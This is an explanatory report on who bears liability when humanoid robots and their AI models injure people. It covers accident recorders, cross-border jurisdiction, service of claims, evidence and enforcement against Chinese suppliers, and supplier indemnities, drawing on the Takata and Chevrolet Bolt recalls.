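No humanoid accident seems to have had a public investigation of that quality. In June 2026, a robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration in China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, writes that the robot was performing martial arts, that the kick was accidental and that the episode ended well. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, links the robot to Unitree's G1 and asks who is to blame.

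*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". They may well be right. If the kick was a scheduled part of the routine, the robot didn't malfunction, and the mistake was to let a child within reach of it or to run the routine with nothing to detect people. Either mistake would point toward the organiser or whoever programmed the show, though the body maker would still have to explain why its robot could kick at full force near a crowd.

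An incident in July 2025 looks more like a fault in the combination. A Unitree H1 hanging from a frame began to thrash and nearly hit the people around it. Cix Liv, whose company REK stages robot fights, said his team had been running a full-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. A program that relies on contact with the floor may keep moving the legs harder when it detects none. This could have happened even if the motors and the program had both passed their tests.

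A dispute can arise even when one company makes both the model and the body of a robot, as Figure AI does. In November 2025 its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

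### Six companies that all deny liability

According to Shaik (2026), in *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems*, a robotic arm at a German car plant misjudged which way round a component was in 2024 and injured a worker. Six parties denied liability, and the claim took 14 months to resolve.

| Party | Its defence |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm met its mechanical specifications |
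| AI vendor | The vision model met the accuracy promised in the contract |
| Integrator | It had followed the vendor's configuration guide |
| Plant operator | It had used the safety rules the integrator recommended |
| Component supplier | The part was within tolerance |
| Insurer | The policy excluded errors in autonomous decisions |

Shaik presents this case as fact, but the abstract names no plant, company or court and cites no source. Readers can't check the case from the abstract, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as evidence of how German claims turn out.

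The illustration is still useful because all six defences could be true. Suppose the contract promised 99.5% accuracy and the arm handled two parts a minute. It would handle 960 parts in an eight-hour shift and could misjudge about five of them without the AI vendor breaching the contract. Somebody needed to make those mistakes harmless, for example with a fence or a sensor that stopped the arm.

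Shaik proposes dividing liability by asking who could have prevented the harm, who could have foreseen the failure, and who knew about limits that the others did not. These questions suit combined failures better than a search for the broken part because they can be answered even when no part was broken. But they require evidence of what each company knew, which a robot's log doesn't contain.

### What a robot's recorder should log

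Investigators can at least use a log to establish what happened. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, modelled on the flight recorder. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one in a staged accident. Volunteers played the witnesses, the investigators and the victim, who was wearing a powered frame on the upper body. The investigators needed to combine interviews with the recorder's data. Anyone investigating the crushed fingers would need both too, because the robot's log won't show that a cleaner bumped the camera.

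When a robot has several suppliers, the most valuable records are those made where one company's part connects to another's. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends keeping the sensor recordings, the state of the robot's behavior, the controller's variables and the position of the robot's body over time. The experiments above suggest some additions.

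| Handover | What to record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras to model | The images the model received, when the camera took them, and the camera's last calibration | Deployer |
| Instruction to model | The exact wording, the model version and any retraining | Deployer or integrator |
| Model to controller | Each command, when it left and arrived, and the command rate | Integrator |
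| Controller to joints | The readings the controller used, the readings it sent to the model, motor effort and software version | Body maker's computer inside the robot |
| Safety system | Whether it detected a person, and whether it limited speed or stopped the robot | Integrator or deployer |

An expert should be able to run the model again and see whether it makes the same choice if the recorder has saved the images, the model version and any random numbers the model used. Models such as GR00T and π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so the same image can lead to different movements if the random numbers differ.

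All the computers also need synchronized clocks. If the AI computer's clock were 100 milliseconds behind the controller's, investigators could see a delay that never happened or miss a real one.

Storage isn't a serious obstacle. The reference humanoid has 75 powered joints, including those in its hands. Recording four values for each joint a thousand times a second, at four bytes a value, takes 1.2 megabytes a second. Three compressed video streams might add 1.9 megabytes a second. The total is about 11 gigabytes an hour, or 90 for an eight-hour shift, which fits on a cheap drive. The robot could overwrite old data each day and keep a permanent copy only after a collision, a fall or an emergency stop.

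Getting usable data is harder. Even if the laboratory has the data, the low-level readings may be in a format only Unitree can interpret. A company may also have reason to withhold a log that shows it was at fault. An integrator could require in its contracts that the robot send a sealed copy of its logs to an insurer or another outsider, in a format all the parties can read. The cameras film everybody at work, so privacy is a fair objection and a good reason to delete recordings of uneventful shifts quickly.

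The law requires much less than this. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a company will have to keep records of its safety software's decisions for one year and a log of the software's versions for five. The rule does not cover a model that only moves crates while a separate scanner protects people. Further logging rules for high-risk AI in machines are due by August 2028.

All new cars in the EU have needed an event data recorder since July 2024, and in the United States federal law gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee. No country seems to require an equivalent recorder for humanoid robots that covers both the AI model and the body. China's proposed identity code for robots wouldn't record the last ten seconds before an accident.

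The records required by EU machinery law are also meant for national authorities checking whether a machine complies with it. That law gives an injured worker no direct right to the records, so the worker would have to ask a court to order their disclosure. The court may presume a defect if a company within its jurisdiction refuses.

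## Whether an injured person can reach a supplier in a rival country

An injured worker who sues a supplier in a rival country may face four obstacles. The supplier may deny that the court has any power over it, the claim has to reach the supplier through official channels, much of the evidence may be abroad, and a court in the supplier's country may have to enforce the judgment. If the worker had an 80% chance of overcoming each obstacle, the chance of overcoming all four would be about 41%.

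### Which American courts can hear the claim

In September 1978 Gary Zurcher lost control of his motorcycle on a California highway and hit a tractor. He was badly hurt, and his wife, who was riding with him, died. He blamed the rear tyre and sued Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese company that had made the inner tube. Cheng Shin sought reimbursement from Asahi, the Japanese company that had made the tube's valve. Zurcher then settled, which left the two companies arguing in a California court over who should bear the loss.

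In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California could not make Asahi, a Japanese valve maker, defend itself there. Eight justices agreed that this would be unreasonable, since Asahi would have to fight in a foreign legal system and California had little interest in the dispute once the injured man had settled. They also thought that Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese tire-tube maker that bought Asahi's valves, would still press Asahi to make them safe because Cheng Shin itself could be sued in California.

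The figures in the case make that last argument doubtful. Cheng Shin bought at least 100,000 valves a year, but it accounted for only 1.24% of Asahi's income in 1981 and 0.44% in 1982. A customer that small can't easily insist on a new valve design. A robot integrator that buys 20 bodies from Unitree has the same problem.

The justices split evenly on whether a parts maker submits to a state's courts just by selling parts it knows will end up there. Four, led by Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted something more, such as advertising in the state or designing the part for its market. Four others, led by William Brennan, thought that knowledge and a regular flow of sales were enough. The ninth justice, John Paul Stevens, saw no need to choose.

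The court tried again in *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011). A three-ton English machine for cutting scrap metal had severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. The manufacturer had an independent American distributor and sent people to American trade shows, but no more than four of its machines had reached New Jersey. The justices ruled six to three that Nicastro could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey. Four of the six said that a company must target the state itself, not just the United States as a whole. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, decided only that a single sale was too little. Breyer left open what should happen when a company sells to the whole world from a website.

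In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to none that Ford could be sued in Montana and Minnesota, where its cars had injured people, even though it had made and first sold those cars elsewhere. According to Wasserman's *Court rules against Ford Motor Company in dispute over personal jurisdiction*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a state's courts may hear a resident's claim when a company "serves a market for a product in a State" and the product injures the resident there. SCOTUSblog reported that Kagan also relied on Ford's continuing ties to owners through maintenance, repairs and replacement parts.

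That reasoning could apply well to robots. A body maker that sends over-the-air updates to robots in Ohio has a continuing connection to their owners, much as Ford does through its repair shops. A model maker that provides updates and technical support to paying customers there is in a similar position. If the model maker only posts a free model on a website, Breyer's question remains unanswered.

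| Supplier | Its connection with the worker's state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | It has its headquarters in California and its legal home in Delaware, and sells throughout the country | Courts in those two states can hear any claim against it, and courts elsewhere probably can too |
| A Chinese model maker | It has paying customers in the state and sends them updates | The court probably has power; free downloads alone make this doubtful |
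| Unitree | It sells through a distributor and updates its robots | The court probably has power where sales are regular, but perhaps not where only one robot has arrived |
| A Chinese actuator maker | It sells actuators to a body maker in China | The result depends heavily on which court hears the case |

The actuator maker's position is closest to Asahi's. But if the injured worker is still suing, the state has a much stronger interest than California had in Asahi, where only a dispute between two companies remained. The worker would also need a court that accepts Brennan's approach, and some do. A Texas Supreme Court justice complained in a concurring opinion that federal courts in Texas use this looser test while the state's own courts use the stricter one. So a worker in Houston might be able to sue the actuator maker in federal court but not in state court.

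The Supreme Court has shown little interest in settling the matter. In January 2026 it refused to hear petitions from Audi and Volkswagen, which California courts had allowed to be sued because of sales by independent distributors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Need to Clear Up Murky Waters of ‘Stream of Commerce’*. The refusal left the California ruling in place but set no national rule. In May the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, filed a brief supporting Samsung in a dispute over vaping products made by companies further down the supply chain. An actuator maker whose motors are used in a humanoid would make a similar argument.

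### The European rule

The EU's jurisdiction regulation, Brussels I, mostly covers defendants based in the EU. If the defendant is based elsewhere, Article 6 generally leaves it to the law of the country where the victim sues to determine whether its courts can hear the case. There are exceptions, including one for consumers suing over contracts with foreign traders who targeted their country.

German law lets a person sue in the court for the place where a wrongful act occurred, and German judges treat the place of injury as one such place. A worker hurt in Leipzig can therefore normally sue NVIDIA, Unitree and even the actuator maker there, without proving that any of them targeted Germany. Finding a court is easier for this worker than it was for Nicastro, but getting a Chinese company to respond to the suit, and then to pay, is still difficult.

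### Delivering the claim

A court normally won't proceed until the defendant has formally received the claim. The Hague Service Convention of 1965 governs delivery between its members, which include China, the United States and all the EU countries. Each has a central authority that receives claims from abroad and arranges delivery. In China this is the Ministry of Justice, and the injured person has to supply a Chinese translation.

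Chinese rules bar anyone abroad from delivering a claim directly to a company in China by post, fax or email, according to the 2026 guide to China from Legal 500, a legal directory. Some American judges have allowed email anyway. The lawsuit can then proceed, but a Chinese court may later refuse to enforce the judgment because the company never received a lawful summons.

The Convention partly addresses delay by allowing an American court to give judgment after six months without proof of delivery, provided the plaintiff used the proper channel and made every reasonable effort to get that proof. China may also refuse a request that it believes would infringe its sovereignty or security.

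An integrator can avoid some of this by agreeing in its purchase contract on how legal papers will be delivered. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), California's Supreme Court upheld an arrangement under which a Chinese company had accepted notice by courier. Chinese courts would probably question that method if asked to enforce the American judgment, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global*. A warehouse worker has no contract with Unitree, so the worker's only safe option is the official channel.

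Delivery to NVIDIA is simpler. The United States doesn't object to foreign claims arriving by post, and an American victim can hand the papers to the company's registered agent.

### Getting evidence out of China

If the court in Leipzig needs the controller's source code and Unitree's record of earlier falls, it can request them under another treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. China accepts pretrial requests only for documents that are clearly listed and directly and closely connected with the case. The worker might get the test report for a particular version of the controller, but a request for "all records of unexpected arm movements" would probably fail. A worker who has never seen Unitree's files can hardly know which documents to name.

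American courts can skip the treaty and use their own rules to order a company to hand over documents, as the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987). The company may then be unable to obey both countries. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. The authorities can fine violators up to five million yuan in serious cases and can close the business. China's personal information law has a similar ban, which could cover video of people near a robot.

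A company can also use these laws as an excuse. A sensible judge would ask whether the company had applied for approval and whether copies of the records already existed outside China. Integrators therefore have good reason to require from the start that a sealed copy of each robot's logs be kept in Europe or America. The new EU liability directive has no express exception for a company whose home law forbids disclosure, so a European court might still presume a defect. But the court must keep its disclosure orders proportionate, and nobody yet knows how judges will treat a genuine Chinese refusal.

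Western laws also restrict the transfer of some evidence. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order is not in itself a valid reason to send personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it. A separate exception allows transfers needed for a legal claim, so a company can often send the relevant minute of video with bystanders' faces blurred. Since 2025 the United States has restricted transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to China, but a single accident log would rarely contain enough data to trigger that rule.

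American evidence is generally much easier to get. A federal law, Section 1782, lets a US court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a lawsuit abroad. The worker in Leipzig could ask a federal judge in California for NVIDIA's test results, and so could a worker in Shenzhen. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, and NVIDIA would argue that its training data was a trade secret.

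### Will the other country enforce the judgment?

If Unitree has no assets in Germany, the worker has to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. China has treaties covering judgments with 37 countries, according to Legal 500. Ten are in the EU: Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Spain. A worker in Milan can therefore rely on a treaty, but one in Leipzig or Texas cannot. China has not joined the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments.

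Without a treaty, Chinese courts require reciprocity to enforce a foreign judgment. They used to demand proof that the other country had already enforced a Chinese judgment, but since 2022 it has been enough that the other country's law would allow this. The court doesn't retry the case, but it checks whether the foreign court had an appropriate connection with the dispute, whether the defendant received a lawful summons, and whether enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. It can also refuse the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss, which matters for the punitive damages that American juries sometimes add. Before ruling on reciprocity, the local court must get an answer from the Supreme People's Court in Beijing, and there is no general deadline.

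Chinese courts recognised 32 foreign judgments between 2016 and 2025, up from two in each of the previous two decades, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. China's top court reported a far higher number, 972 in 2025 alone, according to the law firm JTN (2026). The smaller count leaves out divorces, which probably explains most of the gap. Even if it misses some cases, 32 in ten years is very few for a country that trades as much as China does.

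Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments and refused others. A court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles default judgment against two people who owned property in the city, without reopening the merits, the National Law Review reported. A court in Ningbo later enforced a California judgment, the third American money judgment to succeed in China, according to China Justice Observer's *The Third Time! Chinese Court Recognizes U.S. Judgment* (2022). But a court in Hebei refused to enforce a California default judgment for Sunvalley Solar because Sunvalley and the other company had agreed to arbitrate, as Yu explains in *Silence Is Not Submission* (2025). A large injury award against one of China's best-known robot makers would be a harder test than any of these cases, particularly if Beijing thought that American policy had singled the company out.

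In the opposite direction, an American court has enforced a Chinese judgment in a case unusually close to a robot accident. A helicopter made by the American company Robinson crashed in China in 1994. The Chinese owners first sued in California, where Robinson argued that China was the better place for the lawsuit. They then sued in China, where Robinson didn't appear and the court ruled against it. *Chinese Judgment Enforced in the United States* (Childress, 2009) reports that a federal court in California enforced the $6.5 million judgment in 2009.

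More recently, a New York trial court refused to enforce a Chinese judgment because it considered the whole Chinese legal system unfair. An appeals court reversed that decision. According to Conventus Law, the appeals court pointed out that the defendants had allegedly had a hearing, lawyers and a right to appeal. Transnational Litigation Blog reported that the dispute was still under appeal. If American courts started rejecting all Chinese judgments, China could say that reciprocity had ended, and injured Americans would lose their way to enforce judgments there.

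An injured person with a German judgment against NVIDIA would take it to a court in California or another state where the company has assets. Under state law, courts there generally enforce foreign money judgments if the procedure was fair. NVIDIA would probably pay before that, because it does business in Germany and wants to continue.

### Ten years of lawsuits against Taishan

Thousands of American homeowners struggled through the first three steps against a Chinese manufacturer. The company eventually paid under pressure from an American court, so no Chinese court had to enforce a judgment. Between 2004 and 2006, a housing boom and Hurricanes Katrina and Rita left builders short of drywall (plasterboard), so importers brought it in from China. Some of it gave off a foul-smelling gas that blackened wiring and broke appliances. Most of the affected homes were in Florida, Louisiana, Alabama,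 Mississippi and Virginia, according to Biz New Orleans' *$248 Million Settlement Reached with Chinese Drywall Maker*.

Two groups of companies made most of the drywall. One was Knauf, a German group with a factory in Tianjin. Knauf appeared in court in July 2009, lost a test case over one family's house, and then agreed to a trial repair of about 50 homes. In December 2011 it settled nearly all the claims against it, letting owners choose between money and a full repair. The total cost was about $1.1 billion, according to *In re* (2020), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The same order ended most of the litigation against the other manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum.

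Taishan ignored the first lawsuits, although the homeowners had delivered them properly.

| Date | Step in the case against Taishan |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The court gives a default judgment of $2.6 million for seven homes |
| June 2010 | Taishan appears on the last day for an appeal and denies that the court has power over it |
| April 2011 | Thirteen lawyers question Taishan's witnesses in Hong Kong, but arguments over translation ruin the sessions |
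| January 2012 | The judge travels to Hong Kong to supervise a second attempt |
| September 2012 | The court rules, in 142 pages, that it has power over Taishan |
| January and May 2014 | Two panels of the appeals court agree |
| July 2014 | Taishan misses a hearing about its assets; the court fines it $40,000 and bans it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it takes part |
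| February and March 2015 | Taishan returns to court and pays the judgment and the fine |
| August 2019 | The court gives preliminary approval to a $248 million settlement |
| January 2020 | The court gives final approval |

The seven homes belonged to Virginia couples whom the court treated as representative of about 300 families, according to Claims Journal's *Louisiana Court Rules U.S. Courts Can Handle Chinese Drywall Suits* (2014). The couples waited almost five years for payment after winning. Because theirs were the test cases, most other homeowners waited much longer.

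The ban probably did more than the fine to bring Taishan back. If Taishan or an affiliate broke the ban, the violator would owe 25% of its profits for the year. Taishan returned about seven months later, though it may have had other reasons. American courts would have less of this leverage over a Chinese robot maker that already can't get FCC approval for its new models.

The homeowners also sued Taishan's parent companies. In 2016 the court dismissed CNBM Group, a state-owned parent, because US law protects foreign states and their agencies from most lawsuits. The law has an exception for commercial activity, but it didn't apply because CNBM Group hadn't itself made or sold the drywall in America. A state-owned parent of a robot maker could use the same defence.

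The settlement covered almost 4,000 plaintiffs, so it averaged about $62,000 each. Their lawyers asked for a third of it in fees and expenses, which would leave about $42,000 each. In the Knauf test case, the court had put the cost of repairing one house at about $137,000. The comparison is rough because houses differ in size and some owners had already received money from other sources. Several owners objected that they would get far less than Knauf's victims. The settlement also ended personal injury claims without paying anything for them. The homeowners' lawyers defended it partly because collecting a larger judgment would have been very uncertain.

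Both groups had made their drywall in China. The factory's location mattered less than whether the company behind it was willing to answer in an American court.

### Who bears a loss of €1,000,000

Suppose a robot in Leipzig leaves a worker unable to use one hand, and the loss is €1,000,000. A court assigns 40% of the responsibility (€400,000) to the model maker, 35% (€350,000) to the body maker and 25% (€250,000) to the integrator. In the table, the integrator can pay in full, and legal costs are left out.

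| Companies within reach | Worker receives under joint liability | Integrator's final loss under joint liability | Worker receives if each company owes only its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | €1,000,000 | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Integrator and model maker | €1,000,000 | €600,000 | €650,000 |
| Integrator and body maker | €1,000,000 | €650,000 | €600,000 |
| Integrator only | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €250,000 |

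Joint liability protects the worker only up to the amount the integrator can pay. If the integrator had €600,000 and no insurance, it would go bankrupt and the worker would get €600,000, which is still much better than €250,000.

Some American states divide an uncollectable share among the remaining companies. If the body maker alone were out of reach, its €350,000 would be split between the model maker and the integrator in the ratio 40 to 25. The model maker would then pay about €615,000 in total and the integrator about €385,000. This is fairer to a small integrator than leaving it to cover the whole gap, but it makes NVIDIA pay part of Unitree's share.

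A supplier that can be reached in theory may still be too expensive to pursue. Suppose a claim in China costs the integrator €80,000 for lawyers and translation and has a 40% chance of success. If the body maker's share of the loss is €350,000, the claim is worth €140,000 on average, so the integrator should go ahead. If the worker had only broken a wrist and the loss was €100,000, the body maker's share would be €35,000 and the integrator would drop the claim. A Chinese body maker could therefore avoid paying for frequent small injuries, even if Chinese courts were willing to enforce German judgments.

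### What would make suppliers easier to reach

An integrator that has paid an injured worker is more likely to recover the money from a supplier if their contract has an arbitration clause, though the clause doesn't help the worker directly. Over 170 countries, including China, the United States and every EU member, belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which they enforce each other's arbitration awards. Chinese courts recognised and enforced 108 foreign awards in 2025, according to JTN. Arbitration also avoids the problem in *Asahi*, because the supplier has agreed in advance where to settle disputes.

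Lawmakers could require foreign suppliers to appoint a local agent. This would almost completely solve the problem of delivering court papers, but it would give local courts jurisdiction only if the law also treated the appointment as consent to local lawsuits. The Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to do something like this in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), which concerned an American railway that had registered to do business in the state. Members of Congress have proposed several times since 2010 to make foreign manufacturers appoint agents and accept local lawsuits, but no such bill has passed. The AI LEAD Act includes an agent requirement for AI developers. However, an agent may be only a lawyer's office that receives mail, which would leave the worker with nothing to collect.

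Congress could also let federal courts count a company's dealings with the whole United States instead of one state, which would have helped Nicastro. Four of the justices who ruled against him hinted that Congress might have this power. The argument became stronger when the Supreme Court held, in a 2025 terrorism case, that the constitutional limits on federal courts differ from those on state courts, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Fuld v. PLO*. Judges are unlikely to make the change without Congress. *Personal Jurisdiction in Federal Antitrust Litigation Post-Fuld*, on the same blog, describes a judge who reconsidered claims against a German and a Chinese chemical company after that ruling and dismissed them again.

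Each foreign supplier could be required to place a security deposit, in cash or as a bank guarantee, with a local authority. A worker who won in a local court would collect from that deposit. American importers already post customs bonds, but these guarantee duties and fines, not compensation for injured people.

The amount of the guarantee would have to reflect how long claims take. Suppose 1,000 robots with the same Chinese body cause two injuries a year, each with a loss of €1,000,000. The body maker's 35% share is €700,000 a year. If claims take five years, about €3.5 million will be outstanding at any time. At 2% a year, a bank would charge €70,000 a year for a guarantee of that size, or €70 per robot, which is a small addition to the price of a humanoid. For a newcomer with 20 robots, a guarantee covering its share of just one such injury would cost €7,000 a year, or €350 per robot,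 which is a heavier burden but probably still manageable.

Deposits have two serious weaknesses. A deposit sized for ordinary accidents would run out quickly if a single defect affected every robot, as Knauf's $1.1 billion bill suggests. Deposits are also harder to enforce against model makers, because customs officers can hold a robot's body until its maker pays but can't hold a downloaded model. A government could refuse to let a robot work until its model maker had posted a guarantee, but some developers would respond by withdrawing their free models. A deposit rule that applied only to foreign suppliers might also breach trade agreements. It would be safer to require a deposit from any supplier without enough local assets or insurance, whatever its nationality.

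Victims can sometimes collect money that a company in their own country owes the supplier. If an American distributor owes Unitree $300,000 for a shipment of robots, a court can usually order the distributor to pay an injured worker who has a judgment against Unitree. The worker has to act before the distributor pays Unitree.

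## Whether the cost of a defect returns to the supplier that caused it

Holding the seller responsible for the whole robot makes its suppliers more careful only if the seller can recover the cost of a defect from them. There has not yet been a large public recall of robots to learn from, but carmakers have billed their suppliers for defects for decades, with very mixed results. They recovered only a small part of what Takata's airbags cost them, while General Motors recovered 95% of its charges for replacing LG's batteries in the Chevrolet Bolt.

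### Takata's airbags

Takata was a Japanese company that became one of the world's largest makers of seat belts and airbags. When a car crashes, an inflator burns a chemical propellant to fill the airbag with gas. Takata's propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. The propellant then burns too fast, bursts its metal container and throws fragments at the people in the car.

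Takata's airbag inflators began to rupture in 2003, according to *Takata*, a set of slides for bankruptcy lawyers (Abbott, Freedlander and colleagues, 2018). The defect has killed at least 28 people and injured more than 400 in the United States since 2009, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). At least 20 of the dead were in Hondas.

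Takata gave carmakers false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015, and continued after its inflators had started killing people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The department found that senior executives knew of the falsification for years, but the company disciplined nobody for it until 2015. Carmakers sign agreements with their suppliers to exchange safety documents, but these agreements give little protection when the documents are false.

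By June 2017 carmakers had recalled, or scheduled for recall, more than 60 million Takata airbag inflators in the United States and more than 64 million elsewhere. These figures come from a Takata executive's sworn statement, *Declaration of Scott E. Caudill in Support of Debtors’ Chapter 11 Petitions* (2017). The American recalls now cover about 67 million airbags from 19 carmakers, according to *Takata Recall Spotlight*, a page from the US road safety agency, NHTSA.

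Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in February 2017 and agreed to pay a $25 million fine, $125 million to injured people and $850 million to carmakers. It also owed the road safety agency a $70 million civil penalty, and would owe another $130 million if it broke the terms. The criminal fine could have been as high as $1.5 billion, but the judge thought a fine that large would probably put the company out of business. He said destroying Takata would probably be fair but wouldn't help victims get paid, according to NPR's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme, Will Pay $1 Billion* (2017).

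Four months later Takata filed for bankruptcy. Its American companies listed debts of $10 billion to $50 billion against assets of $1 billion to $10 billion, according to Milbank (2018), the law firm that represented the unsecured creditors. Takata's contracts with carmakers required it to cover their recall costs, and Caudill said that the recall debts alone exceeded the value of the whole group. The carmakers filed claims for more than $45 billion. Key Safety Systems, a Chinese-owned American company, bought nearly everything except the inflator business for about $1.6 billion.

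The carmakers could not let Takata collapse, because they needed it to make replacement parts. It had already produced more than 63 million replacement kits, and they expected to need millions more. An integrator might likewise have to keep paying a robot supplier it was suing if no other company could repair the robots.

The table shows some of the largest known sums. The yen figures are from Bloomberg's *Honda, Carmakers Say They May End Up With Most Takata Costs* (2017), converted at the rate in that article.

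| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota's recall costs that it might not recover | Up to ¥570 billion ($5.2 billion) | Toyota, apart from whatever it recovered |
| Honda's provision for recalls over two years | ¥556 billion ($5.1 billion) | Honda, apart from whatever it recovered |
| Restitution to all carmakers | $850 million | Takata |
| Five carmakers' settlements with car owners | About $650 million | Those carmakers |
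| Fund for injured people under the guilty plea | $125 million | Takata |
| Further money for injured people in the bankruptcy | Up to $130 million | 13 carmakers |

Toyota's share of the settlements with owners was $278.5 million (Insurance Journal, *Toyota, BMW, Mazda, Subaru Settle Takata Airbag Economic Loss Claims*, 2017). Honda then reached a similar deal (Fortune, 2017). The carmakers' contribution for injured people was part of the agreement that allowed the sale of Takata (Carrier Management, 2018).

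The carmakers had to share the $850 million in restitution, which was about a sixth of what Toyota alone feared losing. The court set aside $482 million for carmakers that Takata had defrauded and $368 million for all the carmakers that had bought the inflators, according to PR Newswire's *Takata Airbags Special Master Announces $850 Million Restitution Fund Allocation Program*. MarkLines' *U.S. OEMs receive USD 189 million of Takata restitution* reports that General Motors received $90 million.

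The carmakers may have deserved to bear part of the loss. Lawyers for car owners alleged that several carmakers knew the inflators were dangerous but kept buying them because they were cheap. The criminal case treated the carmakers as victims, and because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles with Takata inflators, this time ones containing a drying agent meant to prevent ruptures. None of these inflators had ruptured, but tests showed early signs that some could. The companies will have trouble recovering much of the cost from Takata, which sold most of its business more than eight years earlier.

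### The Chevrolet Bolt's batteries

General Motors recalled every Bolt it had made, about 143,000 cars, because their batteries could catch fire. Two manufacturing defects in batteries from the South Korean group LG caused the fires, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *LG to Pay GM $2B for Bolt Battery Recall*. General Motors first tried to reduce the risk with software, then extended the recall to all Bolts in August 2021. It announced a deal with LG less than two months later.

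LG agreed to reimburse General Motors for the costs of the Bolt EV recall, which would offset $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion in charges, according to General Motors (2021). *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs* (TTNews) gives the number of cars, which puts the charges at about $14,000 a car, of which General Motors would bear about $700.

LG could pay, and it had made the defective parts. The two companies were also building joint battery plants to supply about 30 new electric models, according to Green Car Reports. A long lawsuit would have put that business at risk for both. The exact contract terms behind the settlement aren't public, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered.

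A supplier can also pay for a defect through lost orders. In 2020 Hyundai recalled 81,701 electric cars with LG batteries. *ESG Integration into Corporate Strategy Value Realization* (2025) reports that LG's share of Hyundai's battery supply then fell and a competitor took over part of it. A customer can move its orders only if it has another supplier.

### When nobody can prove who made the part

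A third case, also involving airbags, went worse than Takata's. Since 2023, Chinese-made replacement inflators have killed 11 people in the United States in crashes they should have survived, according to *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese air bag component* (Shepardson, 2026). The inflators were installed in Chevrolets and Hyundais, apparently as a cheap repair after earlier crashes.

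The road safety agency blames a company in Jilin Province known as DTN. DTN replied that nobody can prove it made the inflators or that they caused the accidents, and that it never sold them directly to the American market. The agency banned the inflators in April 2026, but another driver died in Dallas in August.

| | Takata | LG and the Bolt | Replacement inflators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the supplier pay? | Only a small part | Yes | Unknown |
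| Was the cause clear? | Yes, and Takata admitted the fraud | Yes, two manufacturing defects | The alleged maker denies it |
| Did it have a contract with the carmaker? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Did the two need each other? | Yes, for replacement parts | Yes, for joint battery plants | No |

The cause of the defect was clear, and Takata's customers had contracts and a continuing relationship with the company, but they still lost most of what it owed them because it couldn't pay. The judgment-proof problem can therefore affect a supplier with factories around the world as well as small integrators. Once Takata's likely debts exceeded its value, another ruptured inflator cost its shareholders almost nothing.

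For now, most robot recalls would be much smaller. If repairing a humanoid cost as much as repairing a Bolt, fixing the roughly 5,500 that Unitree sold in 2025 would cost about $77 million. Unitree could pay that from its share offering of nearly $600 million. A young company that makes only robot hands might not survive a recall that size, and even Unitree might not if it had sold a million robots.

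### What supply contracts say

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, and what the buyer has to prove depends on its wording. The slides by Abbott and colleagues compare two clauses. The one they label good for the buyer covers any loss arising from the goods, including the cost of a recall that a government orders. The bad one covers only the cost of events "determined to be attributable to Supplier", which leaves room for a dispute over the cause.

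Carmakers have tried to avoid that argument. In 2013 General Motors introduced contract terms that would let it charge its suppliers for safety recalls. No major supplier had accepted them when they took effect, according to FenderBender's *GM hopes to shift recall burden to suppliers* (2020). Carmakers' schemes for sharing warranty costs often ignore fault, according to the advisory firm Stout. A supplier may have to pay a fixed percentage of the cost whenever its part is involved in a claim, and that percentage may depend on how much of the part the supplier designed.

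Suppliers pay only about a tenth of the American car industry's warranty costs, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto OEM & Supplier Warranty Update*. Some of the rest pays for the carmakers' own mistakes, but in the newsletter's view carmakers also cover a lot that their suppliers ought to pay. Carmakers and suppliers often argue over parts that come back labelled "no trouble found", meaning that the supplier tested the part and says it works.

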